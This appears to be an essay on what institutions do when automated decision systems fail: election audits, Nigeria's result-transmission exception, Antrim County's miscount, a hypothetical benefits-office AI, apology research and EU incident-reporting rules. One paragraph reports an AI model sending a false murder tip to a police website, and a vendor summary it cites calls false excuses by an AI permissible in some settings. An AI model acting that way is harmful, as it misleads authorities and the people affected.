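A risk-limiting audit can't detect a fault in the paper itself. *Auditing Elections*, an online text, defines an incorrect outcome as one that a full hand count of the paper trail would contradict. If someone added 500 forged ballots to the boxes before the scan, or voters didn't notice that a machine had printed the wrong name, the paper would still match the machine count. The audit would also miss people who could not vote, as in New South Wales, and valid mail ballots left uncounted because software rejected their signatures. Officials need separate checks for these problems, such as logging who handled the boxes and comparing the number of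 ballots with the number of voters.

Ballots missing from the machine's list cause a similar problem. Suppose the scanners skip 3,000 ballots, nearly all for the loser. If officials draw only from the machine's list, they can never draw those ballots, and every comparison may match. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites an earlier finding that this kind of audit limits the risk if the list has at least as many entries as there are ballots. Officials can add dummy entries to reach that number and treat each one they draw as a missed vote for the loser.

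The benefits office could also require a full check after a bad sample. For instance, it could promise to reread all 2,000 of a year's refusals if a random sample contained even one wrong refusal. If 40 of the 2,000 were wrong, a sample of 114 would have at least a 90% chance of triggering the full check, provided the rereaders recognized every error. A clean sample would be less reassuring than in an election, though. Election officials can ignore errors too few to change the winner, but every wrongly refused claimant has lost money.

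### Enough trained people

Suppose a larger agency's AI fails with 40,000 claims waiting and five working days until a legal deadline. If each claim takes 12 minutes, the agency has 8,000 hours of work. A caseworker who works seven hours a day can do 35 of those hours before the deadline, so the agency needs 229 trained people. If one in ten is away, it needs 255 trained people on its list. With only 40 people, the work would take nearly six weeks.

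A short-staffed agency would do better to reduce the urgent work than to spend less time on each claim. At three minutes a claim, roughly what West Bengal's judicial officers had, 58 people could meet the deadline, but claimants who were refused would have good reason to dispute the decision. If 5,000 of the claimants can't wait, 29 people could decide those claims in a week. The agency could also pay everyone provisionally. If it normally grants four claims in five, as in the benefits example, about 32,000 of the 40,000 payments would be right, though it might never recover the other 8,000. An election office can't grant both sides' claims provisionally, because only one candidate can hold the seat.

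Nigeria will have many people who can do election work by hand in 2027. News Central's *INEC Sets November Mock Accreditation For 2027 Elections* reports that INEC, the election commission, needs about 1.4 million temporary staff for more than 176,000 polling units, or about eight for each. Officials there count paper ballots and fill in result sheets at every election, whether or not the technology works. Staff at a benefits office that gives its routine claims to an AI don't get regular practice at processing those claims by hand.

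If 15% of the office's experienced caseworkers leave each year and new ones never decide a claim alone, the office will have only 44% as many experienced caseworkers after five years. Those who stay may also get slower or forget unusual rules. The office could prevent some of this by sending a random 5% of claims to caseworkers who don't see the AI's answer. In the benefits example, that means 500 claims a year. Caseworkers would wrongly refuse about five of them, compared with about two if the AI decided them. The three extra wrongful refusals would do real harm, but a second caseworker could catch some of them, and the office could keep comparing its staff with its AI.

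Keeping people ready costs money even in years when nothing fails. Training 229 people for two days a year takes 458 working days, roughly the time of two full-time employees. That is a small expense for an agency with 40,000 pending claims, and most of the 229 could have other jobs in the meantime.

### Drills and triggers

INEC held a large rehearsal on 28 November 2026, seven weeks before the presidential election due on 16 January 2027. allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026) reports that an INEC official blamed the failed uploads of 2023 partly on the volume of data and said the smaller elections since then could not test the system at that scale. The lawyer Inibehe Effiong rejected this explanation and asked what INEC would do if the uploads failed again.

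The rehearsal covered 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the total. Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society group, observed 300 of them and found that only 36% had started by 9:30 a.m., an hour after the scheduled opening. allAfrica's *Can INEC Address Gaps Exposed By Mock Election?* (2026) adds that some officers relied on their own phones for a connection, and that INEC's records did not match its results portal for 453 polling units. *Yiaga flags BVAS malfunctions, 47-ward gap in INEC’s mock election exercise* (Eboesomi, 2026) reports that some devices failed to scan and upload result sheets despite repeated attempts.

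A rehearsal may exaggerate some problems, because a late start doesn't affect who wins office. In the real election for governor of Osun state that August, 94.5% of polling units opened by 8:30, although this is INEC's own figure and covers only one state. The mismatched records were a more useful finding, since INEC had seven weeks to correct them.

INEC also bought 57,000 more of the devices that identify voters and upload results. These can replace broken devices, but they all send results to the same portal. If the portal could not handle the volume in 2023, as INEC's explanation suggests, a second device at each polling unit would not have helped.

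A drill of the manual fallback also requires switching the system off. The benefits office could do this one morning every few months and time its caseworkers on 50 claims. If they averaged 20 minutes per claim instead of 12, the larger agency would need 381 people rather than 229, which is better to learn before the AI fails.

The office should also decide in advance what will make it switch off the AI, since managers who have praised a system in public may keep hoping that the next update will fix it. An outage is easy to define, for example as four hours without a working portal, but a rise in errors is harder. Suppose a large office rereads 100 random refusals every week, normally finds about two wrong, and will switch to caseworkers if it finds six or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 65 weeks. If the true error rate tripled to 6%, the rule would have about a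 56% chance of catching it in any given week and about a 91% chance within three weeks. A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more unnecessary switches to caseworkers.

The public may find such numbers hard to judge. Respondents in *Signed, Sealed, Counted?* had no clear idea what confidence level a signature check should reach before officials reject a ballot. An office could instead publish how many people would get a wrong decision at each threshold.

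### Mistakes by the people who take over

People can be less accurate than the machine they replace. In 2018 Stephen Ansolabehere and three colleagues compared original counts with recounts from two statewide elections in Wisconsin and found that scanners' original counts were more accurate on average than hand counts. In 2023 election staff in Mohave County, Arizona, tested a full hand count on 850 ballots. It took three days and produced 46 errors. Each ballot had dozens of contests, so the error rate per vote was low, but the staff estimated that the same team would need 657 eight-hour days to count 105,000 ballots.

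A few counting errors may not change the result if they fall evenly between the candidates. Suppose hand counters give 0.2% of 100,000 ballots to the wrong one of two candidates. That is 200 ballots, each of which changes the margin by two votes. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by about 28 votes, so a lead of 150 is safe. If all 200 favor the same candidate, they move the margin by 400 votes, which could reverse that lead. Having people from opposing parties count in pairs guards against such one-sided errors.

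The case for paper ballots still holds despite these results, because an institution can keep a paper record without counting all of it by hand. Two people can read 240 ballots slowly and argue over the unclear ones, but a crew counting 100,000 through the night will get tired. A machine count with a hand audit is probably best for most elections, with a full hand count only if the audit or a very close result makes one necessary.

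People who review individual decisions have a different weakness. In the earlier experiments on automation bias, some participants followed wrong advice even when they could check it. Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer errors when a human made the final decision, so a reviewer who always agrees with the AI may reassure claimants without protecting them from its errors.

Small details of the job can encourage this. If a caseworker can approve a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it, a long queue will push her towards approving it. The office could require reasons for both, or for neither. It could also hide the AI's answer until the caseworker has decided. Doing this for every claim would take as long as having no AI, so it makes most sense for appeals and random checks.

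### Nigeria's exception for failed transmission

After result uploads failed in 2023, Nigerian lawmakers had to decide what should happen if they failed again. President Bola Tinubu signed the Electoral Act 2026 on 18 February that year. Section 60(3) requires the officer in charge of a polling unit to sign and stamp the paper result sheet, Form EC8A, and then send the unit's results electronically to INEC's public portal.

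The section also contains an exception that makes the paper form the primary source for adding up and declaring results if transmission "fails as a result of communication failure and it becomes impossible to transmit". That wording is from the version the Senate passed before the two chambers agreed on a final text, as reproduced in the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre's factsheet *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026). Okeke's analysis of the law as signed, *The Electoral Act 2026*, quotes the condition about communication failure and confirms the paper form's role.

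The House of Representatives had passed a version that required real-time transmission with no exceptions. PLAC preferred it, but acknowledged that it didn't settle what would happen to results that were never sent. Some provision for failed uploads is hard to avoid. INEC's chairman called poor connectivity the commission's toughest obstacle to real-time uploads, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *INEC chairman says poor network hinders result upload on IREV*. If only uploaded results counted, a village without a signal would lose its votes, and anyone able to jam a network could erase the votes from a rival's stronghold.

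Opposition parties nonetheless protested against the exception (African Business, *Nigerian government accused of Electoral Act loophole*, 2026). Tinubu's remarks at the signing are unlikely to have reassured them, since he described electronic transmission as merely supportive (Agbakwuru and Umeh, *E-transmission of poll results can't replace manual*, 2026). Critics have long complained of interference with results between polling units and the final declaration, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. A prompt upload makes such interference easier to expose, so an officer who plans to alter a form has a reason to report that the network was down.

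Okeke points out that the Act does not define "communication failure". It could mean no signal, an overloaded server, a broken device, an officer's mistake or deliberate interference. The Act does not require officers to document a failure or anyone else to verify it, and it sets no deadline for the upload. An officer who deliberately obstructs transmission faces up to six months in prison, a fine of 500,000 naira, or both. But a losing candidate who suspects a false report would have to prove that the network was working at that polling unit at the time, even though nobody was required to keep a record.

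Okeke wants INEC to fill these gaps with binding guidelines, which could help but may not protect a losing candidate much. According to PLAC, courts held after 2023 that only a breach of the Electoral Act, not of INEC's guidelines, could void an election. If INEC ordered officers to log every failure and hundreds did not, a petitioner might again have no remedy. A requirement in the Act would give the petitioner a much stronger case.

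INEC has added another check. Officers must type the figures from the paper form into an electronic version, and the device blocks the upload if the figures don't match the number of voters it identified. In a joint statement published by EU-SDGN, a European Union program to support Nigerian democracy, civil society groups objected that a polling unit could now have several versions of its result and that INEC validates uploads out of public view before publishing them. Yiaga Africa's director, Samson Itodo, said in ARISE News' *Samson Itodo* that nobody knew which version would prevail if they differed. Yiaga had asked INEC in July to settle this and to hold public mock exercises (Elijah, 2026, *Clarify Results Transmission Before 2027, Osun Gov’ship Polls, Yiaga Africa Tells INEC*).

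INEC held the mock exercise, and on 30 November it told lawmakers that the paper form remained the primary document, as allAfrica's *NASS Panel, PLAC Query INEC for Introducing New Result Verification Form* (2026) reports. PLAC interprets the law the same way in *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026). But suppose someone alters a form and the device rejects the upload because the numbers don't agree. If the officer can report this as a communication failure, the altered form could become the official result. The Act requires officers to cancel a result with more votes than identified voters, but it helps less if the total is too low or somebody has moved votes between candidates.

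The paper and electronic copies are most useful when officials can compare them. PLAC describes a dispute over the election for governor of Zamfara state after 2023, in which the Supreme Court used portal results to resolve disputed local figures. Where no results reach the portal, the candidates' agents can still compare their own copies of the form, but only for polling units they attended.

### Who decides that the system has failed?

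In Nigeria the officer at the polling unit will usually make the first decision, because the Act names nobody else. That is sensible in an emergency, since voters can't wait for a ruling from the capital. But more than 176,000 officers may apply the exception in different ways, and some will be under pressure from a local party.

A central authority would be more consistent, but it has its own reputation to protect. Kenya's commission blamed poor network coverage in 2017, and the judges said its officials could have traveled to places with a signal. A court is more independent but usually too slow to decide whether a polling unit should switch to paper that evening. Requiring both parties to agree would make the switch credible, but either could block it when a delay suited them.

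An officer could switch to paper at once, and others could judge later whether the switch was justified. The parties' agents could sign a note of the time, the error message and the attempts to send the result. The device could keep a photograph of the completed form and send it automatically when it found a signal. INEC could publish a list of the affected polling units that night, and someone outside INEC could check a random sample of those units against network records.

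Such a list would also show how much the exception could have affected the result. If 900 polling units with 180,000 votes had used it, switching those votes from one candidate to another could change the margin by at most 360,000. The exception could not account for a loss by a million votes, but a candidate who lost by 50,000 would know which forms to examine.

INEC may later need a broader definition of failure. News Central reports that the commission has set up a unit to explore AI in voter registration and the transmission of results. An AI could misread figures on result sheets even if the network transmitted every one of them.

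At the benefits office, neither the supplier nor the manager who bought the AI should have sole control over whether it runs. A supplier may owe a penalty for each day of downtime, and a manager may fear having to explain the purchase. The office could set the AI to switch off automatically based on the weekly check of 100 refusals, and also let the official who owns the system switch it off at any time. Switching it back on should be harder. The office would first need to test the repaired AI on the claims that exposed the fault and on a fresh sample, and have somebody outside the project confirm the results. Until then, caseworkers would keep deciding claims.

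## Disclosing errors and correcting them

While its caseworkers take over, the benefits office also has to decide whom to tell about the wrong refusals, and when. Announcing an error alerts people who would never have noticed it. *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* (Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle, 2026) reports a large field study of ordinary service failures at a food delivery company. Apologizing to customers who didn't know about a failure lowered their satisfaction, trust and repeat business. The researchers advise companies to consider whether customers already know about a problem before apologizing.

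That advice suits late dinners better than refused benefits, because a customer who hasn't noticed a failure has usually lost very little. The 40 claimants know that the office refused them and are short of money as a result, but they don't know that the refusal was a mistake.

### The risk of keeping quiet

Suppose that announcing the errors would lower public trust in the office by 10 points, and a newspaper story about a cover-up would lower it by 30. Keeping quiet then lowers trust more on average if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If each of the 40 claimants independently has a 2% chance per year of discovering the mistake and going public, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, and within two years it is 80%. These figures exclude the chance that staff who know about the mistake will disclose it.

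If the office pays the 40 claimants when it announces the errors, and this halves the loss of trust to 5 points, disclosure serves the office better than silence once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation covers only the office's own interest; the office owes the claimants their money even if nobody would have discovered the errors.

Who discloses an error first also matters. In mock trials, the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found in 1993 that damaging facts hurt a side less when its own lawyer revealed them than when the opposing lawyer did. A newspaper's audience is bigger than a jury and may never see the office's version, so the advantage of going first could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory.

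One reason for the difference may be that concealment changes what people think went wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* draws on older research that separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. Explaining the cause can help after a failure of competence, which is how people would normally see an AI's mistake, but a failure of integrity needs a different response. If the office hid the 40 refusals for a year, few people would still be asking how the AI misread payslips, and explaining it would not address the concealment. Kenya's electoral commission similarly turned a question about its competence into one about its integrity when it refused the court access to its servers.

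Late disclosure of an error can cause anger even when the error did little harm. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Part of that delay passed before the error was detected. The police also had not chosen to use the AI, which probably made them less patient than an agency defending its own system would have been.

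### Explanations, apologies and excuses

Once an error is public, explaining it seems to work at least as well as sounding sorry. In a 2026 experiment that TU Dortmund describes, 261 people used a conversational AI that appeared to fail, after which some versions responded in a human-like way and others explained how the AI had produced its output. Both responses restored trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare a chatbot's routine, empathic and explanatory apologies, and people generally preferred the explanatory ones. This is weaker evidence, because someone can prefer an apology without trusting the chatbot any more.

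Researchers disagree more about whom or what to blame. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of a research paper by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate answers, made an obvious mistake, and then either apologized or did nothing. The researchers measured reliance as how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, although confidence in the advice did not show the same difference.

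A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, an apology that blamed the input (the AI had not received similar images) restored more reliance than one that blamed the AI's own limits. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 55.27), but the F statistic does not measure how much reliance people regained. Blaming the input made no such difference when people rated attractiveness.

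Most earlier studies, however, favor accepting blame over shifting it, though results are mixed, according to the review *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024). In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people, participants thought voice agents were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents sincerely accepted the blame than when they blamed others.

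How human the AI seems may explain some of the conflict. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested this with 193 people, who made stock market choices on an AI's advice over five rounds. A human-like agent restored more trust by accepting blame, and a machine-like one by pointing to outside causes. One possible reason, from *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, is that an explanation of blame repairs trust when it matches what people expect. People may expect remorse from a human-like agent and a diagnosis of the error from a machine-like one.

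A benefits office should be very cautious about applying the finding about blaming the input. The input is the claimant's own payslip, so blaming it could sound like accusing the claimant. The office also chose the AI and decided which documents it would read, so it is responsible whether the fault lay in the model or the data. According to the vendor's summary, a false excuse might be permissible in some settings, such as keeping a user calm during high-stakes navigation. In a contested decision, a false excuse would be a second, deliberate error that the losing side could find.

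The experiments also differ from the office's situation. The AI adviser usually gave the apology itself, whereas a refused claimant would expect to hear from an official. No participant had lost an income because of the error. Most participants judged the AI again within the same session, so the results are poor evidence on whether repaired trust lasts for months.

### Warnings and reassurance in advance

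An office can also tell people about its AI's weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people, who guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and others saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers trained a second model to identify the kinds of people the AI tended to get wrong, and one group of participants saw the AI's accuracy for similar people next to each prediction.

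People working alone averaged 31.2 correct answers out of 40. Those who saw only the AI's predictions averaged 31.6, and those who also learned that it was 80% accurate averaged 31.8, but these differences could be due to chance. People who saw its accuracy in similar cases averaged 32.6, and those who saw its confidence in each prediction averaged 33.0. Both improvements were significant, but even the best group averaged only one more correct answer than the AI alone.

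The warnings helped only when they were accurate. For four of the AI's eight errors, the displayed figure was low, and people who saw it were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its prediction. For the other four, the figure was misleadingly high, and people who saw it were more likely to follow the AI. If the benefits office warns caseworkers that its AI is less reliable for self-employed claimants, they may check those claims more carefully and other claims less carefully. That change is worthwhile if the office's list of weaknesses is nearly complete, but not if it omits the payslips that caused the 40 refusals.

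Other advance messages aim at the rumors that follow a failure. Prebunking rebuts a false claim before people meet it in full. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. An AI wrote the rebuttals, which people read as an article or discussed with a chatbot. A control group got AI-written material on other voting topics. Everyone then read published articles claiming, for example, that noncitizens or dead people on the rolls could swing a state.

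Belief in the rumors rose slightly in the control group and fell in the group that had read the rebuttals. The rebuttals also reduced belief in a set of rumors they had not mentioned. They raised confidence in the national election, but most of that gain had disappeared when the researchers asked again after the vote. By then, Donald Trump's victory had shifted the gap between Republicans and other voters by about one point out of ten, several times the effect of the rebuttals.

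Messages from election officials have had a larger but narrower immediate effect. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) tested a television interview in which Stephen Richer, who had run elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its count. Richer worked with the researchers to record the same words as a public service announcement. In a national survey of 4,538 people, both versions raised confidence in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 on a four-point scale compared with a car advertisement, but had almost no effect on trust in elections elsewhere.

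| Message | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written rebuttals: belief in the rumors (0–10) | −0.32 | −0.20 after one to three weeks |
| AI-written rebuttals: confidence in the national election (0–10) | +0.16 | +0.08, which could be due to chance |
| Official's video: confidence in Maricopa's count (1–4) | +0.27 | Not measured |
| AI's confidence shown with each prediction: correct answers out of 40 | +1.8 | Not measured |

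Both election messages mainly changed beliefs about their own subject. The rebuttals addressed statewide and national fraud, and they did not significantly change people's confidence that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots correctly. Richer's video was about one county and changed opinions of that county. A benefits office would therefore probably do better to explain how it checks its own AI than to praise government AI in general. Telling people that states use different systems helped in a similar way in the experiment by Longoni and colleagues. Neither team tested its message on people who had just seen the system fail, and a video about safeguards could be unconvincing soon after one of them failed.

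### What an error notice needs

After a failure, a useful notice covers what happened, how many cases it affected, whether any outcome could change, how the institution checked this, what affected people can do, and when the next update will come. The number of affected cases means little without the number checked. "The office found 40 wrong refusals" could describe a review of all 2,000 refusals or of only the first 40 complaints, and in the second case there could be hundreds more.

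The part about what people can do should include any deadline, because poor notice caused people in Michigan to miss their chance to appeal in time. The benefits office could reopen the 40 claims itself, pay the arrears without waiting for an application, and give the other refused claimants a new period to appeal. It should also publish the next update on the promised date, even if it has learned nothing new, because people may guess at the reason for a delay.

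Antrim County, a strongly Republican part of northern Michigan, had to correct its results after the 2020 presidential election. Early on 4 November it published unofficial totals of 7,769 votes for Joe Biden and 4,509 for Donald Trump. The totals looked wrong, and the county withdrew them that day. Trump had won the county by 9,748 votes to 5,960.

The error came from how the county handled ordinary software. In October the county had changed the ballots in a few places, then updated only some of its scanners. The scanners without the update counted the ballots correctly but sent their totals under the old numbering. The central software read those totals under the new numbering, so it assigned votes to the wrong names. A partial update also caused the Westchester failure six years later. The table shows what a good notice in Antrim could have covered at two points.

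| Part of the notice | On 4 November | After a hand count on 17 December |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The totals were wrong, cause unknown | Some scanners lacked an update |
| How many votes | Unknown | Biden had 1,809 too many and Trump 5,239 too few |
| Could an outcome change? | Too early to tell for local contests | Not the presidential result, since Biden won Michigan by about 154,000 votes |
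| How officials checked | By comparing the totals with the scanners' printed tapes | By counting every presidential vote by hand |
| What people could do | Candidates could compare the tapes with the published totals | Local candidates could ask for the same check of their contests |
| Next update | A date for corrected totals | A date for a full technical report |

The county's first correction was also wrong. The new totals it published on 5 November included about 2,000 more ballots than the final results. Comparing those totals with the number of people who had voted would have caught the error. The state at first blamed the county clerk for failing to update the central software, then gave a more exact account involving the scanners. It would have been better for the state to say at first that it didn't yet know the cause.

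The December hand count of Antrim County's paper ballots changed Trump's lead by only 12 votes, which was strong evidence that the corrected results were accurate. But the count came six weeks after the error, when the county was already central to claims that voting machines had stolen the election. A resident had sued, and a firm working for his side had claimed in a report that the machines' maker designed them to produce errors. Trump promoted the report. The hand count took only a day, so officials might have done better to hold it in the first week, before so many people had committed to the fraud claims. There is no way to test how many people an earlier count would have persuaded.

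The state also asked Alex Halderman, the computer scientist who had helped to expose the flaw in iVote, to investigate. In March 2021 he reported that human error had caused the wrong totals, that the official presidential result was accurate, and that the firm's main claims were false. He also found uncorrected mistakes in some local contests. One may have changed the outcome of a village proposal on a marijuana shop, which had passed by a single vote. Officials had missed it during the months they spent defending the result of the disputed presidential contest, whose outcome the error could not have changed.

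### Public registers and the duty to report

An error notice is easier to understand if people already know that the system exists. Some governments publish registers of their AI systems for this purpose. Canada's first federal register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all of the entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The register describes what each system is for, who built it, who mainly uses it, what data it draws on and whether it is still in development.

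Das and colleagues found that the register obscures how much discretion staff have, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain outputs. A refused claimant would want these details because they bear on whether a person really considered her case. The researchers think the register presents AI more as a reliable tool than as a way of making decisions that people can contest. None of the fields they list is for known errors or ways to appeal.

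They also found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, but an internal tool can still affect the public. If an AI flags suspicious claims for a caseworker, only staff use it, but a claimant may lose her money because of it. A register could cover such cases by listing the decisions a system influences and any errors found since the last update. Departments would have a reason to underreport, though, if those that looked hardest for errors ended up with the longest lists.

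The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, lists AI used in education, access to essential services and the administration of justice among the high-risk categories. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has the main duty to report. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must do so as soon as it establishes a link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

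The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which is sensible given that Antrim's early explanations needed correcting. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before it tells the authorities. This rule protects the kind of evidence that officials in Honduras lost in 2017.

The benefits office would be a deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

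Those duties do not yet apply to such systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU delayed them by publishing an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. It did so partly because technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). According to Latvijas Banka, incident reporting and deployers' duties will now both start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and exams, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some guides still show August 2026 for incident reporting. That is the Act's general starting date, but the rules that define and govern high-risk systems start later, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows.

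Even then, the 40 wrong refusals might not count as a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Refusals concentrated in one ethnic group would probably qualify, but scattered refusals caused by misread payslips might break only national benefit rules.

The European Commission says in *AI Act* (2025) that one aim of incident reporting is to build public trust. But under Article 73 the reports go to authorities, and no one has to publish them. Deployers of the listed high-risk systems must tell people that AI is involved in decisions about them, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, but that duty does not cover the AI's mistakes. Unless another law required more, the authorities could have a complete report on the 40 refusals while the claimants still believed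 their letters were correct.
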